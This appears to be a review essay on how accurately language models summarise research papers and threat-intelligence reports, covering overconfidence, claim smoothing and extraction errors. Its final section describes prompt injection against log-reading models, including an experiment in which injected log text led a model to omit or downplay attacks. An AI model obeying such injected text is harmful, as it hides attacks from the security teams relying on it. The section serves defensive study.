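Models often rely on abstracts because the full papers are behind paywalls. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested whether this reliance alone could make them too confident. Thelwall gave full articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and asked it to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The usable sample ranged from 193 articles in *Humanities* to 2,955 in *Healthcare*.

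In six of the eight journals, including *Electronics* (1,863 articles), the one closest to computer security, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In *Humanities* and *Social Sciences*, it was about equally strong in all three sections. These results fit poorly with Grawitch's argument that abstracts are the cautious part of a paper, although Thelwall measured how firmly authors stated a result, not how widely they applied it.

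Thelwall showed that abstracts contain stronger claims, at least as rated by one model reading one publisher's journals. That model read each article in full before rating the sections, and it wrote no summaries, so the experiment did not test the warning that a model working from abstracts will pass on their extra confidence. Some extra confidence still seems likely, since a model can't restore a caveat it never received.

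Machine learning abstracts may also be losing caveats. *SciZoom* (2026), which compares scientific writing from before and after language models became common, reports that words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell 22.8% in these abstracts, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Authors' writing tools may be removing cautious words, but a change over time can't show the cause.

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos and found that compression mainly removed conversational expressions of doubt, and that formal ones became relatively more prominent. Security teams that summarise conference talks or podcasts could lose hedges in the same way, because a speaker is more likely to say "I guess it's the same group" than to give a formal confidence level.

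### How models use words of probability

In intelligence reports, analysts judge separately how likely an event is and how strong the evidence is. For example, an analyst might write that an attack is likely but that the evidence is thin. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) tested whether nine models could express both judgements in words.

The researchers simulated a forecasting system that produces 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood. Estimates centred on 0.85 mean the event is probable, and estimates close together mean the forecast is precise. The model used the numbers to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". They repeated this ten times for each of 100 forecasts,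 in six settings and at ten temperatures.

GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, always gave the same answer to the same input. Its calibration score was 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, and no other model did better on either task. Giving the models the summary statistics directly didn't help, which suggests that they had trouble choosing the words rather than reading the numbers.

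The 0.37 looks worse than it is. The score starts with the share of pairs of forecasts in which the stronger phrase went with the higher number:

score = (J / J_max) × penalty

J is the number of pairs in the right order, with ties counting half, and J_max is the total number of pairs. The penalty lowers the score of a model that leaves some phrases unused. Under one version of the penalty, a model that uses two of the seven phrases in perfect order can't score above 0.53.

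All the models used only a few moderate phrases to express uncertainty, which the researchers interpret as a failure. However, the simulated forecasts were all fairly precise. With the paper's settings, the standard deviation of the estimates never exceeds 0.07, so "completely uncertain" would have been wrong for every forecast. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood, so the basic finding holds.

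Choosing a phrase to describe a set of numbers is also a different task from summarising an analyst's judgement, where the model can copy a word the analyst chose, such as "likely". The result is more relevant when a model has to state its own confidence after reading several reports.

### How SmoothScore measures smoothing

Combining several documents is the subject of the most recent of these experiments. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Their method, SmoothScore, uses language models at every step:

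1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, along with any hedges next to them.
2. Two agents read every document that the report cites. One collects quotations that support the conclusion, and the other looks for quotations that limit or contradict it.
3. A model identifies the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as performance or cost, and merges duplicates.
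4. A model files each quotation under the aspect it concerns, so that evidence for and against the same point ends up together.
5. A judge, GPT-5, reads the sorted evidence and scores the conclusion from 1 to 5.

The score depends on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful. A 1 means the conclusion needs no change, and a 2 means it needs an extra caveat. A 3 means an important element, such as its scope or level of confidence, has to change. A 4 means the whole conclusion has to become narrower or openly mixed, and a 5 means it has to be replaced. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

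In one of their examples, a report by GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, concluded that one way of building image-generating models "appears more promising" than another. It cited a paper on a system called Emu3, in which people preferred Emu3's pictures to those of a rival, SDXL. But Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on a benchmark in the same paper. Other cited papers found that the other approach, or a mixture of the two, sometimes worked better. The judge gave the conclusion a 4.

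### Results for seven systems

The researchers asked seven systems 125 questions from four collections and scored 5,674 conclusions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had access to web search. Gemini Deep Research is Google's ready-made research product, and DR Tulu and QUEST are open systems that anyone can run. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four collections.

| System | Mean score | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
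|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 2.49–2.70 | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Even the best systems overstated about a quarter of their main conclusions, by the judge's standard. Sol and Opus 5.5 differed mostly in how many of their conclusions scored 3, which means the general direction was right but an important qualification was missing. Few conclusions from any system scored 5.

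Gemini also cited the most documents, about 39 per report on the largest collection, ResearcherBench, compared with 9 for Luna. This may confound the comparison, because more documents give the sceptical agent more chances to find an objection. The evidence is mixed. Systems that cited more documents tended to score worse, but within a single system, reports with more citations scored about the same as those with fewer.

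Singha Roy and colleagues describe three recurring patterns. The first is unsupported combination, in which a report joins separate findings into a conclusion that nobody tested. One report listed three ways to make a model run faster and claimed that together they would keep it fast at any size. The sources described separate tests of each method, and each method has drawbacks that could cancel out the others' gains.

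Widened scope means that a report leaves out the conditions of a test. The statement that one family of image models needs "substantially fewer parameters" was true in some comparisons, but many models in that family are as large as their rivals or larger. Premature certainty comes mainly from wording. For example, one report claimed that a training method "fundamentally resolves" a problem with uneven data while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the sources, the method reduces the data problem, and privacy attacks remain possible.

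The example closest to security came from a question about GPS spoofing, in which an attacker sends false location signals to a vehicle. Gemini Deep Research wrote that combining satellite data with motion sensors and laser mapping "ensures" that even a perfect fake signal "cannot alter the physical reality of the road ahead". The sources showed that this combination often detects or limits spoofing but can also fail or react late. An engineer who trusted the summary might leave out a further safeguard.

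### How reliable the scores are

Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the first researcher about as closely as the second researcher did, giving the same score on 56% of the conclusions and coming within one point on 93%.

Agreement on serious problems was weaker. The first annotator gave a score of 3 or more to 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 had scored that high. If the same proportion applied to Opus 5.5 on ResearcherBench, its 52% would fall to about 32%, plus any overstated conclusions the judge missed. This correction is rough because the 73 conclusions came from only three systems (Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini).

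The annotated conclusions also suggest that the judge, GPT-5, exaggerates differences between systems. The first annotator gave Luna an average of 1.96 and Gemini 2.71, a gap of 0.75. GPT-5 gave them 1.71 and 3.04, a gap of 1.33. It was more lenient than the annotator towards Luna, another OpenAI model, and harsher towards the other two systems. Favouritism could explain this, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judges, ranked the three systems in the same order, though they gave all three higher scores. The ranking of those three systems is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages, which depend on the choice of judge.

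To check separately whether the collected evidence was useful, the researchers gave it to Sonnet 5 and asked the model to revise its own reports. The reports' scores against an expert-written marking scheme rose by 12 points, compared with about 1 point when the model revised them without new material. The evidence apparently included things that the original reports should have mentioned.

### How many cited pages the systems opened

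A system can cite a page after seeing only a search result. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited, or 19%, and opened none for 45 of its 65 reports. It worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, about a paragraph. Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 cited pages, or 2%, and Opus 5.5 opened 12 of 1,277.

Anthropic's search tool encrypts the page content it returns, so the researchers couldn't tell how much text Claude received from a search. They counted only its separate requests for full pages. Sonnet 5 may therefore have read much more than 2% of its sources, and the figures don't show that it read less than Luna.

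QUEST opened 74% of its citations on the same questions but still overstated more than half of its conclusions. A second model read each page and passed on only the extracts that matched what QUEST was searching for, so caveats could easily be lost. In a further test, supplying both the full documents and instructions to match conclusions to the evidence cut materially misleading conclusions by more than half.

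### Whether newer models do better

Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models generalised more than older ones, but their newest models date from early 2025. Grawitch later tried their three requests on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the study itself as the text, and the same generalisations didn't reliably appear. He calls this an anecdote, and one article isn't enough to establish a trend.

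Invented details seem to be getting rarer. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which uses an automatic judge from the Vectara project, lists hallucination rates of about 16% for GPT-4o, 12% for GPT-4.1 and 6% to 7% for the Gemini 2.5 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 16% is among the highest in that group, although Claude models did best in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. A model can apparently keep the scope of a finding and still add unsupported details, so a team that picks a model for its rank on one measure may get poor results on the other.

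*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (August 2026) reports more encouraging results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers to questions about papers on microbes and cancer, with no invented or distorted statements. Even if the answers were independent, finding no errors in 75 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. All the models tested left out relevant information, often the same information, and the larger models omitted more than the smaller ones.

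People still summarize more faithfully than models do. Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, using material that included long documents, science news and European laws. Human raters preferred the human summary in 66% to 90% of the pairings. On five-point scales, they rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, but they found GPT's and Claude's summaries more coherent. This combination is unhelpful for busy analysts, because it is hard to tell what a summary has left out when it reads well.

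### What carries over to threat research

The changes in wording would matter in security too. "The group exploited this flaw in March" describes an event, while "the group exploits this flaw" suggests a current threat and could move the flaw up the list of those to patch. Unsupported combination could also occur if two vendors each describe part of an intrusion, because a summary might present the two accounts as one campaign by one attacker.

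The rates may not carry over to threat reports. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, GPT-4 Turbo added 30 generalised texts per 100 for medical abstracts but only 3 for the other abstracts, so even a change of journal made a tenfold difference. Threat reports mix past-tense accounts of attacks with present-tense descriptions of how malware works, and the rate could differ between the two. Part of the coding scheme would also need changing. Advisories usually include an instruction to install a patch, so a summary that repeats it should be coded as faithful to the source, not as an overgeneralisation.

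SmoothScore compares a conclusion with the cited documents and assumes that they contain no deliberate falsehoods. If an attacker planted one of them, the sceptical agent could use its false statements as evidence against a correct conclusion. The method also scores only a report's main conclusions, so a report could score 1 on all of them and still contain an IP address with a wrong digit.

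## Tests on professional threat-intelligence work

Most tests on threat-intelligence material measure whether a model can pick the right facts out of a text, and only a few examine the prose an analyst would read. Another complication is that several studies published in 2026 used models from 2024.

Many security benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, but Chen and colleagues point out that analysts almost never identify an attacker by choosing from a set of options. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, from the security vendor SentinelOne, makes a similar criticism of CyberSOCEval, a Meta benchmark that covers 45 threat reports but turns defenders' tasks into exams.

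### Choosing which articles to pursue

Chen and colleagues built CyberThreat-Eval, a benchmark of Microsoft analysts' work, and used it to test GPT-4o (May 2024), o3-mini (January 2025), and mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that they had fine-tuned on Microsoft's security data. The analysts rated 488 articles for triage and labelled 1,310 indicators and 1,565 ATT&CK techniques. They also chose 412 articles for which the models had to write short accounts of the attacker and the incident's root cause.

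| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage from a short description | Precision | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| | Recall | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Triage from the full article | Precision | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| | Recall | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Indicators | Precision | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Techniques | Precision | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
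| | Recall | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Account of the attacker | Accuracy, 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Account of the root cause | Accuracy, 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

In triage, the models accepted nearly every article the analysts wanted, but also many they didn't. The recall figures are consistent with a total of 99 wanted articles. If that total is right, GPT-4o found all 99 when it had the full texts, but it accepted 326 articles altogether. Using it would have cut the analysts' reading by a third, and about 70% of the remaining articles would have been irrelevant.

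The strictest model, o3-mini, accepted only 226 articles when it worked from short descriptions, but it rejected nine that the analysts wanted. Those nine are probably the more serious problem, because analysts can discard an irrelevant article in a minute but may never see one the model rejected.

Every model had higher precision with the short description than with the full article, and recall was at most slightly lower. A summary may therefore be a better input than the original for this one task, perhaps because a long article contains more details that look important.

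The models also gave each accepted article a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and they matched the analysts' priority 55% to 60% of the time. When they searched the web for more on 55 incidents, GPT-4o found an average of 3.5 pages per incident with new information, o3-mini found 3.0, and the fine-tuned models found fewer than 0.4.

### Extracting indicators and techniques

Precision for indicators looks fairly good, but the results tables don't include recall, so it is unclear how many of the 1,310 indicators the models missed.

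In one published error, a model took a commit identifier beginning "96ad4e" from an article and reported it as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file. A commit identifier marks a saved version of source code. The mistake is easy to make because Git, the most widely used system for tracking code, normally creates these identifiers with SHA-1, so they look just like file hashes. Only the surrounding text shows the difference. A checker that searched the article for the string would find it and approve the error.

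Techniques were much harder to identify. If the published figures pool all the articles, GPT-4o listed about 1,275 techniques, of which about 355 were correct, and missed about 1,210. In another example, a model gave the number T1556.004 the name "Bypass User Account Control", but in ATT&CK that number refers to tampering with the login process on network devices. That name is wrong, but some of the other mismatches may be defensible because choosing a technique takes judgement.

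Newer models have done better on related tasks. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) used models to turn threat reports into playbooks for rehearsing an attack. With the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), an average of 74% of the techniques in a playbook also appeared in the report. About 5% of the generated steps had technique numbers that don't exist in the ATT&CK version used.

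A playbook can have high precision and still omit many of a report's techniques. One report contained 54 techniques, and its playbook listed 21. Of those, 19 were correct, so the playbook missed the other 35.

### Extracting the context of an indicator

A list of addresses is more useful if it shows what each address did. SentinelOne's *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph* tested five models from 2025: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. The models had to select only the indicators that played an active part in the attack and leave out, for example, a legitimate website that the threat report mentions while describing normal traffic. They then filled in details about each indicator.

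One of those details was whether the attacker owned a domain or had broken into somebody else's. A security team can block an attacker's own domain outright. If the domain belongs to a hacked supplier, the team may prefer to block a few pages and keep the rest of the site available. A summary that calls both "malicious domains" omits the information the team needs to choose between these responses.

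The researchers checked the results against 343 indicators and 1,859 labelled details, and call the findings preliminary. The models took an average of 3.3 minutes per report, and human analysts took 41. SentinelOne describes this as a speed-up of more than 18 times, although dividing one average by the other gives about 12. The higher figure may be an average of the models' separate speed-ups. The times and the accuracy scores for the details cover only the indicators each model found, so missing the difficult ones did not count against a model on either measure.

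Layout caused some of the omissions. Models missed indicators in dense tables, such as those with several hashes in a row and no clear headings. The system also read only text, so it never received commands or code shown in screenshots.

Other disagreements arose because the reports were ambiguous. Suppose a report about an attacker's control servers ends with a list that includes an IP address, with no explanation. One analyst might record the address as a control server, while a stricter one would record its purpose as unknown. SentinelOne accepted both answers. It also measured how often a model switched between acceptable answers when it reread the same report, which Mezzi and colleagues did not measure. Switching occurred even at a temperature of 0.

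The models could answer "None" when a report gave too little evidence, and the researchers counted both unnecessary uses of "None" and guesses made when "None" was the correct answer. A prose summary has no field for "None", so unless the model writes that the report doesn't explain the address, the reader will see either a guess or nothing.

### Copying values into a standard format

Converting threat indicators into STIX requires almost no interpretation. In *Trust But Verify*, a SANS research paper from July 2025, Peterson gave ChatGPT-4o (May 2024) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) 200 indicators to convert, made up of MD5 hashes, web addresses and IP addresses. Both models produced valid STIX every time, but they altered or left out some of the values, especially the hashes. Gemini did better overall.

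These errors are hard to catch automatically, because software that checks only the format would accept all the files. A hash with one wrong character would match nothing, and the security team could take that as a sign that its computers were clean.

A later SANS paper, West's *Assessing the Feasibility and Effectiveness of AI in CTI-Driven Threat Hunting* (September 2026), covers the next step, in which analysts use a report to search their own systems for signs of an attack. West gave ten recent threat reports to GPT-4o, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, measured how accurately they extracted indicators, and tested model-written search queries in two commercial security products. The abstract gives no results. GPT-4o was more than two years old when the paper came out, so the study is weak evidence about the newest models.

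### Results for 2026 models

In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) tested three more recent models in September 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, which anyone can download. These models are older than Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, which Singha Roy and colleagues tested on research reports.

Vasan and colleagues gave the models raw evidence of attacks instead of published reports. They ran 49 malware samples in a sandbox, an isolated system that records everything a program does, and set aside 45 of the resulting logs for the final test. They also re-enacted five real intrusions on a test network. In a separate task, the models converted an analyst's finished notes on four of those intrusions into STIX files, which had to link each program to its file hash and to the techniques the attackers used it for.

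| Task | Measure | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators in sandbox logs | Precision | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| | Recall | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Techniques in sandbox logs | Precision | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| | Recall | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Links in STIX files | Precision | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| | Recall | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The logs contained an average of about 33 labelled indicators each, and a model returned about ten. The models tended to report values that looked malicious and to overlook ordinary-looking ones, such as files in a legitimate program's folder that the malware had changed. The low recall probably overstates how much information the models missed, because many of the labelled indicators were nearly identical file paths produced by a single action.

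The technique scores are far above those in CyberThreat-Eval. Newer models may well be better, but the two tests used different material and labels, so the size of the improvement is unknown. For ten techniques, all three models still missed cases where the evidence was present and reported the technique where the evidence was absent. They evidently had information about these techniques but misjudged whether the log supported them.

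On the STIX task, the models kept every indicator and technique from the analyst's notes, in contrast to Peterson's results. Their mistakes were in the links between items. GPT-5.5 found all 38 correct links but added 29 that the notes didn't support, such as one attaching a hash to the wrong program.

The researchers also tested how well the models could remove details that identify the victim before a report is shared. They added 92 such details to four published incident reports. When the prompt put privacy first, GPT-5.5 missed only one but also removed 50 harmless values. When the prompt put usefulness first, the model missed ten. The instruction changed which kind of mistake the model made, and asking for a summary that is "brief" or "safe to share" seems likely to have a similar effect.

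### How extraction errors change a summary

Wrong links are probably the most dangerous of these errors in prose. Suppose a report describes a remote-access program and, separately, the theft of passwords with another tool. The summary "the attackers used the remote-access program to steal passwords" would be false, but searching the report for each name would not reveal the error, because the report mentions both the program and the theft. A team that relied on the summary might look for the theft in the wrong place.

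*An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how accurate details can combine to describe an attack that never happened. The system used GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) to break 20 threat reports into steps, each with the conditions it needed and the result it produced. It fully recovered 300 of the 334 steps in the answer key, partly recovered 32 and missed 2. GPT-5.5 drafted the answer key, and Claude Opus 4.8 and people reviewed it, so the system would not be marked down for missing a step that they all overlooked.

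One report covered several groups that spread the Sodinokibi ransomware at different times. Some sent phishing emails, some broke in through remote-desktop connections, and others went through companies that manage their customers' IT. The system gave computers from separate incidents the same label, "victim_host", so it treated them as one machine. It then produced an attack path that started at an IT provider, continued with stolen remote-desktop credentials and ended with the ransomware. The report supports each step but doesn't describe any attack that followed the whole path.

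In a report on Mac malware, the system merged two ways of installing it. One used a disk image and installed a 2019 version, and the other exploited software flaws and installed a 2021 version. The system linked the flaws to the 2019 version and left out the 2021 version. This one mistake would put both an omission and a false statement in a summary based on that output.

Extraction scores can also underestimate how good a summary would be. A two-paragraph summary shouldn't list 33 file paths, so low recall on those paths may not matter, but leaving out the one flaw that attackers are exploiting could make the summary useless. Standard precision and recall weight every item equally, so a test meant to predict summary quality would have to give more weight to the facts that affect what the security team does next.

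### Accounts of attackers and root causes

CyberThreat-Eval comes closer to testing summaries. For each of its 412 articles, the models wrote a profile of the attacker and an explanation of the root cause, including how the attack worked and which flaws it exploited. GPT-4o then scored the texts from 1 to 5 on relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity, coherence and attribution.

All four models received higher accuracy scores for root causes than for attackers. Chen and colleagues suggest that identifying who was behind an incident requires more inference than describing how it happened. Describing attackers also required more outside knowledge. For an article about a group called WIRTE, a model wrote only that the group was linked to Hamas and the Gaza Cybergang, but the analysts wanted its history since 2018, its usual victims and its methods. A model could therefore receive a low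 score without misreporting its source.

The accuracy scores for attackers are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o averaged 1.5, close to the lowest score, which the marking scheme defines as "factually incorrect or inconsistent". Yet the researchers report that a typical analyst comment on such texts was "generally accurate but sparse". The judge may have given short answers low accuracy scores because they left out information.

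Before the main test, senior analysts reviewed the judge's verdicts on about 100 articles, and the researchers revised the judge's instructions over two rounds. Agreement between the analysts and the judge then exceeded 95%. That figure may be too high, because the analysts reviewed the judge's verdicts instead of scoring the texts independently.

### Two nearly identical columns of scores

The scores for attacker profiles contain a more serious problem. The results for o3-mini and the fine-tuned GPT-4o match to three decimal places on three of the six criteria and differ by 0.001 on the other three. When the two models ran within Microsoft's Threat Research Agent, which adds outside sources and expert feedback, their scores were identical on all six criteria. Chen and colleagues don't explain either match.

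The 0.001 differences between the two columns are too small to come from different scores on the same 412 articles. Scores are whole numbers, so changing one score by one point would move the average by about 0.0024. The differences look more like rounding, and the most likely explanation is that both columns contain the same model's results.

This affects the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning can greatly improve attacker profiles. The clearest evidence for that conclusion is the rise in GPT-4o's relevance score from 1.5 to 4.0. If the 4.0 belongs to o3-mini, it isn't evidence about fine-tuning. The two models' root-cause scores do differ, so the finding that models explain root causes better doesn't depend on the doubtful column.

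### A summary that analysts preferred

Chen and colleagues used a model as judge partly because of a small pilot. They compared two summaries of a single article about Water Gamayun, a Russian group that exploited a flaw in a Windows management tool. Analysts called the shorter summary "sparse" and preferred the longer one. The shorter summary scored higher on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap (0.342 to 0.306), but slightly lower on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning (0.710 to 0.715).

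The longer summary also contains claims that don't appear in the reference text printed beside it. For example, it dates the group's activity to "at least April 2024" and describes the group as skilled at blending in with normal system operations. A strict test of faithfulness would count these additions as unsupported, even though they may be true and the analysts valued the extra context. A team that chooses a model by asking analysts which summary they like could end up with a model that adds more from outside the source.

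### Summaries of real incidents

The most direct test of summaries used internal incident records instead of published threat research. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) the investigators' notes from 50 closed cases handled by Google's security team and asked for a summary of each. There were ten cases each of phishing, malware, exposed credentials, cloud intrusions and cryptocurrency mining. Fifteen analysts read the case details and compared two unlabeled summaries, the model's and the one a colleague had written at the time.

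The analysts preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons, or 61%. They noted that the model had left out important details in 35% of the comparisons and introduced factual errors in 42%. Several analysts could judge the same summary, so these percentages don't show exactly how many of the 50 summaries were faulty. The researchers took the errors from the reasons analysts gave for their choices, so the count leaves out any error that an analyst missed or didn't think worth mentioning.

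Investigators write their notes while they work, so the notes can include early theories that later turn out to be wrong. If a model repeats one of these theories as a finding, its summary is more certain than the investigation was. Published threat reports usually contain fewer of these theories because someone has edited them, but most are much longer than the notes on a phishing email. The rates from Google therefore might not apply to threat reports, and they come from a small, old model.

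In *Evaluating LLMs as a Bridge Between Cyber Threats and Business Risk*, published by SANS in August 2026, Aguilar (2026) tested how one open-weight model summarized real incident reports for managers, using five increasingly elaborate prompts. An AI system and an independent analyst scored the results against the same marking scheme, so the AI's scores could be checked against the analyst's. The abstract doesn't name the model or give the number of reports or the scores.

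### Three proposed causes

In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that many errors come from the nature of threat information, not just from general weaknesses of language models. They tested fifteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 (all from 2025), and traced the failures to three causes.

Misleading correlations occur when a model treats unrelated things as connected because they appear together. Microsoft's monthly security bulletins list many unrelated flaws. When a threat report cited PrintNightmare, a Windows printing flaw listed in one of these bulletins, GPT-5 wrongly inferred that attackers had exploited all the flaws in the bulletin in the same campaign. A summary with that error could lead a security team to patch dozens of flaws as emergencies.

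Sources can contradict each other because security advice changes and vendors disagree. After the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange servers, some advisories described the patches as a complete fix, while others warned that web shells, the hidden back doors that attackers had installed, would survive patching. A system using a Qwen model treated the patches as a complete fix. Conflicting reports were among the most common problems, appearing in about 22% of the cases that people labelled.

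The third cause is that models generalise poorly to new threats and can treat them like older ones. The researchers' example is the 2023 attack through MOVEit, a file-transfer product, which spread to many organisations through their suppliers. A model underestimated the damage because it classed the attack as ordinary ransomware with a single victim. MOVEit is an odd example of a new threat, since the attack was widely reported and may have been in the models' training data.

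Many tasks had no single right answer, so Meng and colleagues looked for failures by measuring how closely the output matched a reference text. They checked a few examples at each level of similarity by hand and labelled most of the rest by their similarity score. This method could count a correct answer as a failure if its wording differed from the reference. Four language models then sorted the failures by cause, and people settled uncertain cases. The totals for each cause were close to those from human labelling, but individual labels could still be wrong.

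To test whether these causes were real, the researchers changed details that shouldn't affect an answer, such as the date or the victim's industry, and recorded how often the answer stayed the same. For example, if a model names the same attacker in six of ten altered versions, its consistency score is 0.6. A low score suggests that irrelevant details are affecting the answer. The researchers then combined the answers to the altered versions, giving less weight to uncertain ones.

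Combining the answers to altered versions of the question improved every model on every task. GPT-5's F1 for detecting false flags, which are clues planted to frame another group, rose from 0.68 to 0.77. But the comparison was with a single ordinary answer, and combining several answers can help even when nothing has been altered. A better control would have been to combine the same number of answers to the unaltered question. Dates can also be relevant, because when two advisories conflict, the newer one is often right. Meng and colleagues themselves recommend preferring it.

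The test of targeted remedies is better evidence that the causes differ. For general-purpose models, selecting and dating sources more carefully cut the rate of errors caused by outdated advice from 17.5% to 4.3%, while instructions on how to reason cut it only to 10.5%. The reasoning instructions worked better against errors caused by irrelevant factors such as a victim's location, leaving a rate of 5.7%, compared with 10.5% with improved sources. Even with both remedies, general-purpose models still failed on unfamiliar kinds of attack 7.9% of the time, and models specialised in security 11.3% of the time.

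## Experiments with manipulated sources

The errors described so far came from models misreading sources that no one had tampered with. An attacker who can write some of what a model reads can also cause errors deliberately, by planting either instructions for the model or false statements for it to repeat.

### How an attacker can reach a summary

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the analyst's request and the document to be summarised as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from the rest.

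False content in a source can reach readers without any such weakness, because even a faithful summary repeats it. A human summariser could make the same mistake, and models can also repeat false breach stories that no attacker planted.

An attacker can write to some sources much more easily than others. Malware is the easiest, because the attacker writes the whole file. Logs are almost as easy to write to, because a public web server typically records the web address a visitor requests, the browser they claim to use and any username they try, all of which the visitor chooses. On forums, any user can add a comment. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) report in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that text added to one such page can steer research agents' answers to a whole class of questions.

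Almost anyone can set up a convincing security blog, and researchers can post preprints without peer review. Official advisories are harder to corrupt, because an attacker has to break into the publisher's site or get a false report past its staff. A fake advisory on another site is much easier to produce, and a model that searches the web might find it.

### Injected text in security logs

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested what an outsider could achieve through logs. Their attacker can send traffic to an organisation's public servers but has no password, no access to the internal network and no way to change the logs once they are written. The attacker knows that a language model reads the logs but hasn't seen the model's instructions.

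GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had to classify log entries as malicious or harmless, summarise them and recommend a response. The researchers tried four kinds of injected text against four set-ups, one of which had no defence. Each test used 200 synthetic log entries, of which 120 recorded an attack. Only those 120 contained injected text. An injection counted as successful if the model called the attack harmless, omitted it from the summary or played it down, or advised against acting on it.

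The table shows the success rate of the most effective injection, with the average for all four kinds in brackets.

| Defence | Classification | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% (21%) | 96% (38%) | 39% (21%) |
| Log fields marked as untrusted data | 17% (8%) | 75% (31%) | 37% (13%) |
| Fields marked, suspicious text removed | 22% (11%) | 35% (19%) | 21% (9%) |
| Fields marked, output limited to fixed choices | 33% (12%) | 38% (16%) | 20% (8%) |

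Summaries were the most vulnerable, probably because they can go wrong in more ways than a label can. The researchers counted no explicit verdicts of "benign" from the injection that succeeded 96% of the time. Instead, the model left the attack out or described it mildly, so software that searched summaries for that verdict would have missed nearly every success. The count of zero may be too low, though, because the paper's example of a successful injection includes the phrase "classified as benign".

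The paper's main result for defences is that the average success rate of injections fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with limited output. These averages understate the risk because they include kinds of injection that rarely or never worked, and an attacker can choose a kind that works. Against the most effective injection, limiting the output protected summaries no better than removing suspicious text did. For classification, marking the fields as untrusted worked better alone than when the output was also limited.

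Pandey and Bhujang didn't test the combination of removing suspicious text and limiting the output, which would be an obvious next step. Their results tables cover only the malicious entries, so it is unclear whether the defences caused more false alarms on harmless ones.

The tables include no results for logs without injected text, so they don't show how often the model would overlook attacks without it. But one kind of injection failed in all twelve combinations of task and defence, so the model could evidently recognise the attacks in the logs when the injected text had no effect on it.

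The model also read each entry separately, so nothing else in its input contradicted the injected text. An incident summary normally draws on many records, including some that an outsider can't influence. But a real attacker could inject text into many entries and adjust it after a failure, which the study didn't allow.

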